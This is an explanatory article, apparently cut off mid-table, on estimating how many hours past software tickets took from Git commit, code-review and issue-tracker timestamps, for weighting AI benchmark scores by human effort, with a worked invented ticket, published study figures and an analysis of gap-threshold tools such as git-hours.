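# Estimating how long past engineering tickets took from commit, review and tracker timestamps

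## What the records contain and what counts as effort

Effort reconstruction means estimating how many hours engineers spent on past software work from the timestamps their tools recorded. Few people keep a timesheet for every task, but the tools record the time of nearly every step, such as opening a ticket, committing a code change or requesting a review. Researchers have used these timestamps since at least 2004, mostly to study how teams work or to predict how long bugs take to fix.

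People who build tests for AI systems have a newer use for them. A test builder can take tickets that engineers have already finished, give an AI system the code as it stood before each fix, and check whether the system's own change works. If the builder then simply counts solved tickets, correcting a typo in a settings file weighs as much as a week of debugging. Weighting by hours avoids this. The time-weighted score is

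S = sum(t × s) / sum(t)

where t is the hours an engineer spent on an item and s is 1 if the AI system solved it and 0 if not. Suppose three tickets took 2, 6 and 32 hours and a system solves the two short ones. It has solved two thirds of the items, but S is 8/40, or 20%. The outcome s comes from running the system's change. The hours t usually come from nowhere in particular, since nobody measured them, and how much harm a wrong t does to S depends on which items it misjudges.

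### The records and their timestamps

A ticket is an entry in an issue tracker, a program such as Jira or Bugzilla where a team lists bugs and planned changes. Each ticket has a status, such as "Open", "In Progress", "Resolved" or "Closed", which people update as the work proceeds. According to *Bug Analysis Towards Bug Resolution Time Prediction* (2024), Jira records when a bug report was created and last edited, and for each status change it records the old status, the new status and the time of the change. Jira also records who made each change. Some teams keep a worklog as well, in which engineers enter their hours by hand, and if they do so carefully, there is little left to estimate from timestamps.

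The code is kept in a version-control system, usually Git. When an engineer reaches a point worth saving, they make a commit, a stored snapshot of the code with a name, a message and a date. In older centralised systems such as Subversion, a commit goes straight to a shared server. *The Promises and Perils of Mining Git* (Bird, Rigby and colleagues, 2009) explains that a Git commit stays in the engineer's own repository until the engineer pushes it elsewhere or a colleague pulls it. The date on a Git commit therefore normally comes from the clock of the machine the engineer was using.

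When the change seems ready, the engineer opens a pull request, which proposes the change to the rest of the team. Colleagues review it by reading the code and leaving comments, an approval or a request for revisions. Somebody then merges it into the main branch, the shared code that everyone builds on. A site such as GitHub records when the engineer opened the pull request, when each reviewer submitted a review and when the merge happened, all by the server's clock. It doesn't publish when a reviewer started reading.

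That omission can be large. In *Enabling the Study of Software Development Behavior with Cross-Tool Logs*, Jaspan, Jorde and colleagues describe InSession, a private Google system that joins the logs of dozens of the company's development tools. When they added events for a review window gaining or losing focus, measured review activity rose by about two hours per engineer per week, time that the earlier logs had missed. An outsider working from an ordinary repository has no focus events.

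### An invented ticket

The following ticket is invented so that its true hours are known exactly. The team works from 10:00 to 18:00. One engineer takes on the repair of a fault that slows training. The fault is in the data loader, the code that feeds training examples to a machine-learning model.

| When | What happens | Timestamp left behind | Active time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mon 10:00 | Engineer moves the ticket to In Progress | Status change, 10:00 | – |
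| Mon 10:00–12:00 | Engineer reads the code and reproduces the fault | None | 2 h, author |
| Mon 13:00–15:30 | Engineer writes the fix | Commits, 14:00 and 15:30 | 2.5 h, author |
| Mon 15:30–Tue 09:30 | An 18-hour test run proceeds without attendance | None | – |
| Tue 10:00–11:00 | Engineer checks the results | Commit and pull request, 11:00 | 1 h, author |
| Thu 14:30–15:00 | A colleague reviews the change | Review, 15:00 | 0.5 h, reviewer |
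| Thu 16:00–17:00 | Engineer revises the code | Commit, 17:00 | 1 h, author |
| Fri 10:00–10:15 | The colleague reviews it again | Review, 10:15 | 0.25 h, reviewer |
| Fri 12:00 | Engineer merges the pull request | Merge, 12:00 | – |
| Next Mon 10:00 | Engineer closes the ticket | Status change, 10:00 | – |

True active time is 6.5 hours for the author and 0.75 hours for the reviewer, counting the clicks to merge and to close the ticket as zero. The ticket, the commits and the pull request together hold ten timestamps, and only the first marks the start of a stretch of work. The others fall at the end or in the middle of one, as the 14:00 commit does. Two hours of reading and reproducing the fault left no timestamps of their own, and neither did the test run, although a training cluster might have its own log of the run.

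### Four quantities that share a name

Ask how long this ticket took and there are at least four defensible answers.

Elapsed time is the time between two recorded events, such as a ticket's move to "In Progress" and its closure, or the merge if a shorter count is wanted. It includes nights and waiting, so it generally overstates effort. It is also the easiest quantity to get and is common in the research literature. *Code Red* (2022), a study of 39 proprietary codebases, defines "cycle time" as the time a ticket has the status "In progress", then builds its own measure, Time-in-Development, by combining status changes with commit times. *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* (2022) has a field for the minutes between a ticket's first "In Progress" and its "Resolved", which it calls an approximation of the time the team took. The dataset also has two other proxies, one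 for implementation alone and one that includes code review and testing, so its users must choose among three columns that could each be mistaken for hours worked.

Studies sometimes label elapsed time as effort. *Towards an Interpretable Analysis for Estimating the Resolution Time of Software Issues* (2025) splits a ticket's life into time before, during and after work. The middle part again runs from "In Progress" to "Resolved", and the paper states that it "represents the actual effort given by developers". But this interval also includes time when developers aren't working. If the engineer of the invented ticket had pressed "Resolved" at the merge, it would include three nights of sleep before the review began.

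The author's active time is a different thing: the hours in which the person who made the change was working on it, here 6.5. The cleanest definition comes from teams that did measure. Under the Team Software Process, a method whose users log their work minute by minute and share the logs with the Software Engineering Institute, developers write down when each session starts and ends and how long interruptions lasted. *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?* (2016), which draws on 268,726 such time logs, computes the time for a task as

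active time = sum over sessions of (end − start − interruption)

Unattended test runs and lunch breaks add nothing to this sum. Git, Jira and GitHub record none of the three terms on the right, so anyone reconstructing effort has to infer all of them.

That formula covers one person. Summing it over everyone who worked on the item gives total active time, which is 7.25 hours for the invented ticket. The Team Software Process logs work this way. When three people spend 30 minutes reviewing a design, the database receives three entries that add up to 90 minutes. Jaspan and colleagues separate coding time, reviewing time and what they call shepherding time, which the author spends answering a reviewer's comments. On the invented ticket, the hour from 16:00 to 17:00 on Thursday is shepherding. It belongs in the author's total, but a method that stops counting when the pull request opens would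 miss it.

Another measure of effort is the time a fresh engineer would need, meaning someone competent who has never seen this code. Timestamps don't measure it, because the fresh engineer never did the work. The engineer in the example might have written the data loader two years ago and gone straight to the suspicious function, which a newcomer might need a day to find. A fresh engineer can also need less time than the original engineer did, because a test builder who rewrites a vague ticket into a clear task description removes some of the work of figuring out the problem.

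The right choice of t depends on the claim that S has to support. If the claim is that an AI system could have done a certain share of the authors' work, with people still reviewing every change, the right weight is the author's active time, because the reviewer's 0.75 hours would remain. For a claim about the team's whole labour, it is the total. For a claim about how difficult an item is for someone without prior context, it is the fresh engineer's time, which can't be estimated from past records without a further assumption about how much the original engineer already knew. Elapsed time is useful for predicting when work will be done, but it isn't the right weight for any of these three claims.

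### Where the timestamps go wrong

The timestamps are often inaccurate as well as sparse. Every Git commit has an author date, which is when somebody first made the commit, and a committer date, which is roughly when somebody last modified it. The two are usually identical, but they differ when an engineer amends a commit, copies it to another branch ("cherry-picking") or rebases.

Rebasing rewrites a series of commits, usually to place them on top of the newest version of the main branch. According to Bird and colleagues, an engineer who rebases can also reorder commits, delete some, squash several into one, or flatten parallel branches into a single line. Engineers often do this to tidy a branch before others see it, so the public history may not match what happened. Suppose the engineer on the invented ticket rebases at 11:50 on Friday, just before merging. All four commits now have a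 committer date of about 11:50 on Friday, but their author dates are still Monday, Monday, Tuesday and Thursday.

*Escaping the Time Pit* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2021) recommended the author date for most studies, but *Pitfalls and Guidelines for Using Time-Based Git Data* (Flint, Chauhan and Dyer, 2022) recommended the committer date. The later paper is about ordering commits, and committer dates should never decrease along the chain of commits, whereas author dates can legitimately go backwards. For estimating hours of work, the older advice looks better because the author date is closer to when the code was written. However, amending a commit normally leaves the author date unchanged, so if an engineer commits at 14:00 and spends until 16:00 improving that same commit, the author date is still 14:00 while the committer date is 16:00. Someone reconstructing hours should therefore read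 both dates and treat a gap between them as a sign of later handling, which may have been two hours of work or one automatic command.

A squash merge loses more of the record because it replaces all the commits of a pull request with a single new one. Many teams prefer it because it keeps the main branch short. The main branch would then contain one commit for the invented ticket, made at noon on Friday, and nothing from Monday, Tuesday or Thursday. GitHub generally keeps the original commits with the pull request, so they can be recovered there, but not from a copy of the main branch alone. If the engineer had squashed the commits privately before opening the pull request, no public copy of them would exist.

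Clocks can also be wrong. Flint and colleagues searched about 54 million commits for three kinds of impossible dates: those before 19 November 1990, when the early version-control system CVS came out; those earlier than the date of a parent, the commit they build on; and those later than the dataset's own date.

| Dataset | Commits | Before CVS existed | Earlier than a parent | In the future |
|---|---|---|---|---|
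| SourceForge (Subversion) | 15,063,073 | 46,266 | 65,238 | 75 |
| Java (Git) | 23,229,406 | 3,612 | 13,599 | 11 |
| Kotlin (Git) | 11,022,118 | 6 | 2,635 | 0 |
| Python (Git) | 5,427,215 | 20 | 12,275 | 4 |

These shares are small. Even in the Python set, the worst of the three Git sets for ordering errors, only about one commit in 440 has a date earlier than a parent's. The absurdly old dates, such as 1 January 1970, are harmless here because they are easy to spot. Most of those in the Git data came from git-svn, a tool for moving between Subversion and Git. The ordering errors matter more because they look plausible. Their median size was 2.7 hours in the Kotlin data, 7.9 in the Java data and 11.1 in the Python data, which is comparable to the invented ticket's total of 6.5 hours. Flint and colleagues speculate that wrong time zones may have caused the gaps of up to a day, and drifting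 clocks those under a minute.

The counts are also lower bounds, because the search left out merge commits to avoid false alarms and can only find an error that reverses the order of two commits. If an engineer's laptop runs an hour fast all week, every commit is stamped an hour late, but the order of the commits and the gaps between them are still correct. The error matters when someone combines these timestamps with another source. For example, GitHub's server might record a pull request opening at 11:00 on Tuesday, while the commit inside it is stamped 12:00. Flint and colleagues found real cases where timestamps from different clocks were mixed. In one, a commit made on GitHub's website at 5:56 pm followed a parent commit stamped 6:39 pm, evidently made on a machine with the wrong time.

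Among other remedies, they suggest discarding everything from before 2014, which by their count removes about 98% of the bad commits. That figure deserves some doubt because the Java dataset, though labelled 2019, was gathered in 2015, so a 2014 cutoff leaves little of it, good or bad. A more useful finding for a test builder is that 20 projects accounted for 59% of the bad commits. Whether the dates are sound depends largely on the repository, and a short script can check them by comparing each commit with its parents. Of 290 papers at the Mining Software Repositories conference that used time data, 192 mentioned no filtering or cleaning, which suggests that most researchers don't check.

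Data from the Bugzilla tracker has no time zones, so a comment stamped 02:00 could have been written late at night in Berlin or in the afternoon in California. *Abnormal Working Hours* (2017), a study of Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, took the zones from the code repository by matching e-mail addresses. This worked for only 2,637 of 145,691 contributors, but they had written 53% of the comments.

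Even with an accurate clock, a status change records when someone got round to updating the ticket, which may not be when the work happened. *A Method to Identify and Correct Problematic Software Activity Data* (Zheng, Mockus and Zhou, 2015) checked Mozilla's tracker against the number of tickets one person could plausibly fix in a day. On most active days a person marked one ticket as fixed, and on nine days in ten three or fewer. The maximum was 209, too many for one person to fix in a day, so someone was updating a list of tickets in bulk. Three causes recurred in a sample of 200 suspicious tickets: the team had tracked the work in another system, the tickets had lain dormant for a long time, or somebody had marked a batch as fixed after the patches were already in the code. Over 10% of the values examined were problematic, and the share was rising.

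Some of this clearing is good practice because it keeps a backlog meaningful. *Issue Tracking Ecosystems* (2025) describes advice to close old bug reports that an organisation does not intend to address soon, with three months of inactivity as one proposed limit. "Closed" may therefore mark a decision to do nothing, so a test builder needs a linked code change before treating a closing date as the end of any work.

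Zheng and colleagues propose setting a ceiling on fixes per person per day, flagging every ticket above it, and replacing the flagged closing date with the date of another event from the same ticket, such as the last comment. They took the date of the last commit as the best available estimate of when the work ended, and the corrected dates were 50% closer to it than the originals. But a daily ceiling only catches bulk closures. It would miss the invented ticket, which closes 70 hours after the merge, on a day when its engineer may have closed nothing else.

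## Ticket and pull-request intervals, and the wait for review

The simplest way to get hours from timestamps is to subtract the time a ticket entered "In Progress" from the time it left, or the time a pull request opened from the time it merged. This gives elapsed time rather than effort. Many repositories have no better data, so a test builder who has to use an interval needs to know what it includes.

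### Computing the two intervals

Time in status is the difference between a ticket's move into a status, such as "In Progress", and its next move out, both taken from the tracker's change log. It is harder to calculate when a ticket enters the status twice. Suppose an engineer starts a ticket on Monday morning, moves it back to "Open" on Tuesday morning to handle something urgent, restarts it the following Monday morning and resolves it a day later. Adding the two periods in progress gives two days, but subtracting the first "In Progress" timestamp from the "Resolved" timestamp gives eight.

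The main time field in *A Versatile Dataset of Agile Open Source Software Projects* uses the longer span. The dataset's online documentation (Tawosi, Al-Subaihin and colleagues, 2022, *The TAWOS Dataset*) gives no formula for the other two time fields, so a user would have to recompute them from the change log to learn how they treat an interrupted ticket.

Often the log isn't detailed enough for that. Tawosi, Moussa and Sarro (2022), in *On the Relationship Between Story Points and Development Effort*, used 37,440 user stories (tickets that describe something a user wants) from the same dataset and had to approximate development time where the actual time was missing. Jira projects usually have opening and closing dates, but only some have times for entering and leaving each phase, according to *Some information on story point estimates for 16 projects* (2024), a post on the software-engineering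 data blog Shape of Code. Recorded times can also be too coarse. One project in the TAWOS data belongs to the LSST Corporation, a non-profit involved in astronomy research. According to another Shape of Code post, the project's start and end times are not fine enough to relate single stories to hours.

The open-to-merge interval is more reliable because a server records both timestamps and nobody has to remember to update a ticket. But what it means depends on habit, since some engineers open a draft pull request on the first day and others wait until they think the work is finished.

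Both intervals come out in clock hours, so a change that opens on Friday afternoon and merges on Monday morning seems to have taken most of three days. The usual correction keeps only the part of the interval that overlaps the working day:

working hours = sum over working days of max(0, min(interval end, day's end) − max(interval start, day's start))

The invented ticket's pull request opened at 11:00 on Tuesday and merged at 12:00 on Friday, 73 clock hours later. With a working day from 10:00 to 18:00, counting lunch as working time, the pull request was open for 7 working hours on Tuesday, 8 on Wednesday, 8 on Thursday and 2 on Friday, or 25 in total. The ticket took exactly a week to go from "In Progress" to "Closed", so 168 clock hours become 40 working hours.

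Multiplying clock hours by 40/168, the working share of a week, shrinks short intervals far too much. It happens to give the right answer for the status interval, but it gives 17 hours instead of 25 for the pull request. For a pull request that opens at 10:00 and merges at 14:00 on the same day, it gives just under one hour instead of four. A test set with many small fixes will have many such short intervals.

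The formula requires local time. The TAWOS dataset stores every date in Coordinated Universal Time (UTC), so applying a 10:00–18:00 window to it without knowing where the team is can give badly wrong results. In summer, a Californian team with those hours works from 17:00 to 01:00 UTC, so a pull request that it opens at 11:00 and merges at 17:00 local time would get zero working hours instead of six. The error matters less for long intervals. The invented ticket's pull request, for example, would come out at 24 hours instead of 25. Tawosi and colleagues mention that Jira stores times with a zone offset, so a builder with access to the original tracker may be able to avoid the problem.

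People also work outside the window. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examined whether 802 developers at a mid-sized business-software company had started working longer. The study took dates and weekends in the company's home time zone and counted an event as off-hours if it fell more than five hours from a reference hour for that developer's weekdays in 2024. By that generous standard, 7% of events were off-hours in early 2025 and 11% in April 2026. The conversion formula drops hours outside the window, so if an engineer opens a pull request at 20:00 and merges it at 22:00, the item has zero weight and does not count towards the score.

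Written rules about review time can be just as ambiguous. Kudrjavets, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Mining Code Review Data to Understand Waiting Times Between Acceptance and Merging*, quote Google guidance to give feedback within 24 "(working) hours", which would literally be three eight-hour days. The guidance for Chromium, Google's open-source browser project, is to respond within 24 hours, excluding weekends and holidays, which means one weekday.

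### What fills the interval

Because the invented ticket's true hours are known, its open-to-merge interval can be taken apart completely.

| Part | When | Clock hours | Working hours | Active time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first review | Tue 11:00–Thu 14:30 | 51.5 | 19.5 | – |
| First review | Thu 14:30–15:00 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 h, reviewer |
| Wait for the author | Thu 15:00–16:00 | 1 | 1 | – |
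| Revision | Thu 16:00–17:00 | 1 | 1 | 1 h, author |
| Wait for the second review | Thu 17:00–Fri 10:00 | 17 | 1 | – |
| Second review | Fri 10:00–10:15 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 h, reviewer |
| Wait for the merge | Fri 10:15–12:00 | 1.75 | 1.75 | – |
| Total | | 73 | 25 | 1.75 h |

Converting to working hours removed three nights, or 48 hours. Of the remaining 25 hours, 23.25 are still waiting time. If the team ran automated tests on each new version of the pull request, as many teams do, those would add more time when nobody needs to be working on the change.

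Only one of the author's true 6.5 hours of work falls inside the 25-hour interval, because the author did the reading, wrote the fix and checked the results before the pull request opened. The interval therefore includes 24 hours that weren't the author's work and leaves out 5.5 hours of work. The reconstruction ratio (reconstructed hours over true hours) is 25 divided by 6.5, or 3.8, which reflects only the net effect of these two errors and so makes the interval look like a simple overestimate.

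These two errors can cancel. If the colleague had started reading at 11:00 on Tuesday and everything afterwards had taken as long as before, the interval would have been 5.5 working hours. That looks like a good estimate of 6.5, but the interval would still contain only one hour of the author's work. Plausible totals therefore don't show that the method is measuring effort.

The status interval does contain all 6.5 hours, but it also contains 33.5 others: 24 during the pull request, 6 between merge and closure, 2.5 during Monday afternoon's test run, and 1 for lunch on Monday. Its ratio is 6.2. A tracker with a separate "In Review" status would have given a much closer figure. If the engineer had moved the ticket to that status on opening the pull request, it would have spent nine working hours in progress, though this would leave out Thursday's revision.

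An outsider can't draw up the table above for a real pull request because the site doesn't record when a reviewer begins to read. The timestamps are enough for the coarser split that He and colleagues use. They call the time from first commit to opening "coding lead", the time from opening to the first human review "pickup", and the rest, up to the merge or closure, "review lead". Open-to-merge is pickup plus review lead. For the invented ticket, coding lead is 5 working hours, pickup is 20 and review lead is 5. Coding lead leaves out the three hours the engineer worked before the first commit at 14:00 on Monday.

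Automated reviewers can distort the split between pickup and review lead. Bots accounted for about 38% of the review entries at the company. Some respond within seconds, and counting that response as the first review cuts pickup to seconds and moves the wait for a human reviewer into review lead. He et al. therefore start review lead at the first review or comment by a person other than the author.

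If every item waited equally long, the wait would only move the time-weighted score closer to the unweighted share of tickets solved. Real waits vary a great deal, often for reasons that have little to do with the work.

### How long changes wait

Kudrjavets and colleagues collected 569,914 code reviews from projects that use Gerrit or Phabricator, two review tools that record approval as a separate event. They kept the 350,043 in which someone other than the author approved the change before it was merged. The times below are medians in hours, apparently clock hours, counted from when the author published the change for review. The last column gives the median share of the time from publication to merge that came after approval.

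| Project (tool) | Reviews | Median lines | First response | Approval | Merge | Share after approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eclipse (Gerrit) | 2,259 | 32 | 16.2 | 25.5 | 36.6 | 0.09% |
| GerritHub (Gerrit) | 16,509 | 27 | 2.9 | 14.2 | 20.9 | 0.63% |
| LibreOffice (Gerrit) | 11,567 | 18 | 15.8 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 0.01% |
| OpenStack (Gerrit) | 134,391 | 15 | 4.3 | 52.8 | 62.2 | 1% |
| Blender (Phabricator) | 6,365 | 24 | 8.4 | 19.9 | 63.2 | 29% |
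| FreeBSD (Phabricator) | 14,820 | 17 | 4.4 | 9.6 | 58.3 | 63% |
| LLVM (Phabricator) | 66,221 | 51 | 5.5 | 23.5 | 69.6 | 32% |
| Mozilla (Phabricator) | 97,911 | 26 | 5.5 | 14.3 | 46.5 | 48% |

The median change is 18 lines in LibreOffice and 17 in FreeBSD, and FreeBSD's reviewers approve sooner, yet the FreeBSD change takes nearly three times as long to merge. LibreOffice uses Gerrit, which by default starts the merge automatically once a change has its approvals, whereas FreeBSD uses Phabricator, where a person has to do it. Lines are a poor measure of effort, so the FreeBSD changes could be harder, but that wouldn't explain why the extra time comes after approval. A test builder who mixed items from the two projects and weighted them by open-to-merge time would be weighting them partly by whether the review tool merges automatically.

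The means are much longer than the medians. LLVM's mean time to merge is 378 hours, against a median of 70, with a standard deviation of 1,434. In a test set with a similarly skewed distribution, a few neglected changes could determine the score.

Kudrjavets and colleagues also read a random sample of reviews in which the first response took longer than eight hours. Reviewers mentioned the delay in only 2% of them, and most of those who did said they had been busy with something else. A reviewer who responds late may therefore have spent four minutes reading the change or a whole afternoon.

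GitHub projects are harder to split up because many don't record approvals. When Kudrjavets and colleagues checked 100 of them at random, only four used GitHub's formal review feature. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2021), in *Pull Request Latency Explained*, worked with the whole interval from opening to closing instead, for 3,347,937 pull requests in 11,230 GitHub projects. The median depended heavily on who closed the pull request and whether anyone commented:

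| Who closed it | No comments | With comments |
|---|---|---|
| The author | 0.5 hours | 22.5 hours |
| Somebody else | 5.2 hours | 48 hours |

The longest of these medians is 96 times the shortest. Part of the gap is probably real, since people comment more on changes that are difficult or faulty. But a solo maintainer who merges a week of his own work after half an hour would get a tiny weight for it.

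Zhang and colleagues then fitted regression models to find which factors are associated with a long interval. Among pull requests with comments, the time to the first response accounted for 58.7% of the variance that the model explained, and the number of comments for another 31.4%. The wait for a response is part of the interval, so the strong relationship between them is partly due to how the interval is defined. Still, the result is consistent with the invented ticket, where the wait for the first review is most of the total.

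Their results also give the best reason to use the interval at all. In a model limited to what was known when the pull request was opened, the length of the description and the amount of changed source code together accounted for two thirds of the explained variance, and both were associated with longer intervals. The interval therefore carries some information about the work, although this model fitted less well than the one that included events during review.

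Automated tests also lengthen the interval. For pull requests that authors closed themselves, the median was 5.2 hours in projects with automated tests and 0.9 hours in projects without them. For those that somebody else closed, the medians were 24.4 and 15.4 hours. The tests may not be the whole cause, because projects that use them may differ in other ways, such as having stricter standards. Within the projects with automated tests, longer test runs went with longer intervals. This matters for machine-learning items, whose tests may involve training a model.

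Evidence from Microsoft comes closer to an experiment. *Nudge* (2020) describes a service that estimates when a pull request is overdue, infers whether the author or a reviewer is holding it up, and sends a notification. Over 18 months it did this for more than 8,500 pull requests in 147 repositories, and their completion time fell by over 60% on average. Most of the time saved was presumably waiting, because a notification doesn't reduce the coding or reviewing a pull request needs. But the 60% applies to pull requests that were already overdue, and ordinary ones have less waiting time to cut.

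None of these studies compares the interval with measured hours. Graves and Mockus modeled effort directly and found that a change's interval did not predict it. Meta has abandoned an interval metric of its own.

### Queues under AI-written code

The wait for review also changes over time within one organisation. In June 2025 the chief technology officer at the company that He and colleagues studied set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. By April 2026 the volume of pull requests had grown to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers had grown to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer's load had roughly doubled.

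Among pull requests that received at least one written comment from a human reviewer, the 90th percentile of the time from first commit to merge rose from about 63 hours to a peak near 114, and was still around 73 in 2026. For all merged pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours in 2025 and then fell. It fell because the company had begun to merge more changes without human review, not because human review got faster. The share of pull requests with any human review dropped from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%.

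So two changes from this company that took the same amount of work could have very different intervals, depending on the month and on whether a human commented. A builder who takes test items from 2024 to 2026, perhaps so that some are newer than a model's training data, would be mixing items from several review queues with different waits.

He and colleagues also compared pull requests that the company had labelled as AI-authored with others by the same author in the same month, adjusting for size. After the mandate, the AI-authored ones waited about 15% longer for their first human review, then took about 20% longer to be merged or closed. Their coding lead was about 3% shorter. The labelled changes may have been harder in ways that size doesn't capture, so this doesn't prove that AI authorship causes the delay. But if the tools save authoring time and the changes then spend longer in review,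 the interval can rise while the author's hours fall.

### The reviewer's own hours

Google has measured the time its engineers spend working on code reviews, excluding time spent waiting for a reviewer. To identify reviews that had gone badly, Egelman, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2020), in *Predicting Developers' Negative Feelings about Code Review*, combined logs from the company's tools for reviewing, searching and editing code and for reading documentation. They matched activity to individual changes using identifiers such as the review's number or the engineer's workspace. "Active reviewing time" is the total time all reviewers spent viewing, commenting or otherwise working on the change, including looking things up in other tools. "Active shepherding time" is the time the author spent actively working on the change between the request for review and the merge, also including activity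 in other tools.

| | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active reviewing time | 14 seconds | 4 minutes | 48 minutes |
| Active shepherding time | 2 seconds | 13 minutes | 112 minutes |

Kudrjavets and colleagues cite earlier research in which a typical review at Google, Microsoft and in open-source projects took about 24 hours from start to finish. The two medians total about 17 minutes, or roughly 1% of that time. The comparison is rough because the figures come from different samples and the sum of two medians isn't necessarily the median of the combined time.

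The logs miss in-person conversations and may miss some of the silent reading that Jaspan and colleagues caught with window-focus events. Even if the true median were twice as high, it would be tiny compared with the wait. The spread is a bigger problem for anyone without such logs. Reviewing time at the 90th percentile is 12 times the median, so a builder who allows five minutes per approval can't expect to be close for any given item.

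Whether an AI system's score should count these hours depends on what the score is used to claim. A score about the code authors' work leaves them out, since colleagues would still have to read the changes. Human reviewers at the company He and colleagues studied left about 9% more comments on AI-authored pull requests than on comparable ones, so there is little reason to think that colleagues can skip this reading when AI writes the code.

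A score that covers the whole team's labour has to include reviewing, but passing the item's tests is then a weak criterion for success. Showing that a change works doesn't establish that it would have passed review or that the team could have skipped the review.

The hour the author spent shepherding the change through review is also hard to credit, because an AI system in a test usually gets no review comments to answer. Whether the system should get credit for that hour depends on whether the tests check what the reviewer asked for. Counting the hour is fair if the reviewer wanted the data loader to handle an empty file and the final tests include one, but if the reviewer wanted clearer variable names, the system gets credit for something nobody checked.

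### Repairing the intervals

The most sensible correction is to subtract the waits. For the invented ticket, that leaves the 9 working hours from "In Progress" to the opening of the pull request, plus any later time when the author had to act next. Before approval, the only such period was from the first review at 15:00 on Thursday to the new commit at 17:00. The total is 11 hours, for a ratio of 1.7 instead of 3.8 or 6.2. The remaining 4.5 excess hours are Monday's lunch, 2.5 hours of unattended testing and the hour before the engineer turned to the reviewer's comments.

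Without a reliable tracker, the count has to start at the first commit. It then comes to 7 hours, close to the 6.5 hours the author worked, but only because two errors happen to nearly cancel. The count misses three hours of work before the first commit and includes 3.5 hours of waiting.

Authors also often update a change while it waits, which subtraction doesn't account for. Kudrjavets and colleagues found that authors updated the code after approval in 16% to 46% of reviews, depending on the project, with Mozilla the highest. Most of these updates were meant to improve the code or resolve conflicts with other people's changes. Subtracting all the time from approval to merge would leave out this work. But if all that time were kept whenever there was an update, a two-minute fix on the third day would add three days of waiting to the estimate.

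Another repair is a cap, which replaces every interval above some limit with the limit. A cap is easy to apply and stops a forgotten pull request from dominating the score, but it treats a neglected change and a long one the same way. In the earlier example of tickets that took 2, 6 and 32 hours, a system that solved the two short ones scored 20%. A cap of 16 hours raises that score to 8/24, or 33%, even though every recorded time was exact. Where waits are long, a cap also removes differences it should preserve. With a limit of 48 clock hours, more than half of the LLVM changes would get the same weight.

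To account for differences between teams, a builder can divide each interval by its team's median, so that a change in FreeBSD counts as long only if it was long for FreeBSD. This removes the effect of merge settings and slow reviewers, at least on average. It also removes any real difference in difficulty, so a team that works on hard training failures and a team that updates documentation end up with the same typical weight. The result is also relative, so converting it to hours requires a sample of items with measured effort.

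The scatter within a team remains. For example, dividing every LLVM interval by 70 leaves the neglected changes as far above the rest, in proportion, as before. Some builders might instead give every item its team's median. This removes the scatter but makes all of a team's items equal, so the score within that team is again a count of solved tickets. A median also describes only the period it comes from. At the company with the AI mandate, a builder would need separate medians for different months, and probably for changes with and without human review. Splitting the data this way would eventually leave some groups with too few pull requests to give a stable median.

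## Grouping commits into work sessions

Engineers commit while they work, so commit times leave out most of the waiting that fills a pull-request interval. The usual way to turn commit times into hours assumes that if two commits by the same person are close together, the person was working in between. If they are far apart, it assumes the person stopped at some point and uses a guess for how long the work before the later commit took.

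### The gap-threshold algorithm

The free command-line tool git-hours, which Kimmo Brunfeldt put on GitHub in 2014, does this in about 30 lines of code. According to Ecosyste.ms' *git-hours*, a copy of the tool's documentation in an index of open-source software, the procedure for each author is as follows:

1. Sort the author's commits by time.
2. For each commit, calculate the gap since the author's previous commit.
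3. If the gap is no longer than a chosen threshold, add the gap to the total.
4. If the gap is longer, or there is no previous commit, start a new session and add a fixed allowance for the work before its first commit.

The result is

hours = sum of the gaps within sessions + allowance × number of sessions

Both the threshold and the allowance are 120 minutes by default. A separate version in Go, also listed on Ecosyste.ms, keeps both values. The tool's npm page, *git hours*, suggests a threshold of 240 minutes for developers who commit less often. Brunfeldt also warns that the results might not be accurate enough for billing.

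DX, a company that sells software for measuring engineering teams, applies the same procedure to the commits of a single pull request. Its *GitHub Pull Request Time Estimation Algorithm* gives a threshold of 60 minutes and an allowance of 15 minutes, so a pull request with one commit counts as 15 minutes.

The invented ticket has four commits, at 14:00 and 15:30 on Monday, 11:00 on Tuesday and 17:00 on Thursday. Here are the author's hours under three settings, each written as threshold/allowance in minutes:

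| Day | True hours | git-hours default (120/120) | 30/30 | DX default (60/15) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 4.5 | 3.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tuesday | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Thursday | 1 | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Total | 6.5 | 7.5 | 2 | 1 |

The git-hours default looks accurate here only because its errors partly cancel. It misses an hour on Monday, when the engineer worked for three hours before the first commit, and adds an hour each on Tuesday and Thursday. With the other two settings, the 90-minute gap between Monday's commits exceeds the threshold, so each of the four commits starts a new session and the total is four allowances.

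For this ticket, the allowance matters more than the threshold. Any threshold from 90 minutes to just under 19.5 hours produces the same three sessions, which total 7.5 hours with a two-hour allowance. But the documentation also suggests an allowance of 300 minutes for people who work five hours before their first commit of the day, which would raise the total to 16.5 hours.

After a squash merge, the main branch has one commit for this ticket, and the default gives it 2 hours. If a test builder runs the tool on each squashed item separately, every item gets 2 hours regardless of how long it took, so the time-weighted score equals the share of items solved. Running the tool on the whole main branch isn't much better, because it then measures the time between merges. If an engineer merges two changes ten minutes apart, the later one gets ten minutes, even if each took a week.

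### How commit habits drive the result

When the threshold and the allowance are equal, the algorithm has a simpler form. Each commit adds either its gap or the threshold, whichever is smaller:

hours = sum over commits of min(gap, threshold)

An author's first commit counts as having an infinite gap before it, so with the git-hours defaults, an item with n commits can never get more than 2n hours. This ceiling depends on how often an engineer commits, which varies a lot between engineers.

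Suppose a second engineer does the same work on the invented ticket, at the same times, but commits after every half-hour of work, and so makes 13 commits instead of four. A third engineer commits only once, at the end.

| Commits for the same 6.5 hours | 120/120 | 60/15 | 30/30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 12 hours | 5.5 hours | 6.5 hours |
| 4 | 7.5 hours | 1 hour | 2 hours |
| 1 | 2 hours | 0.25 hours | 0.5 hours |

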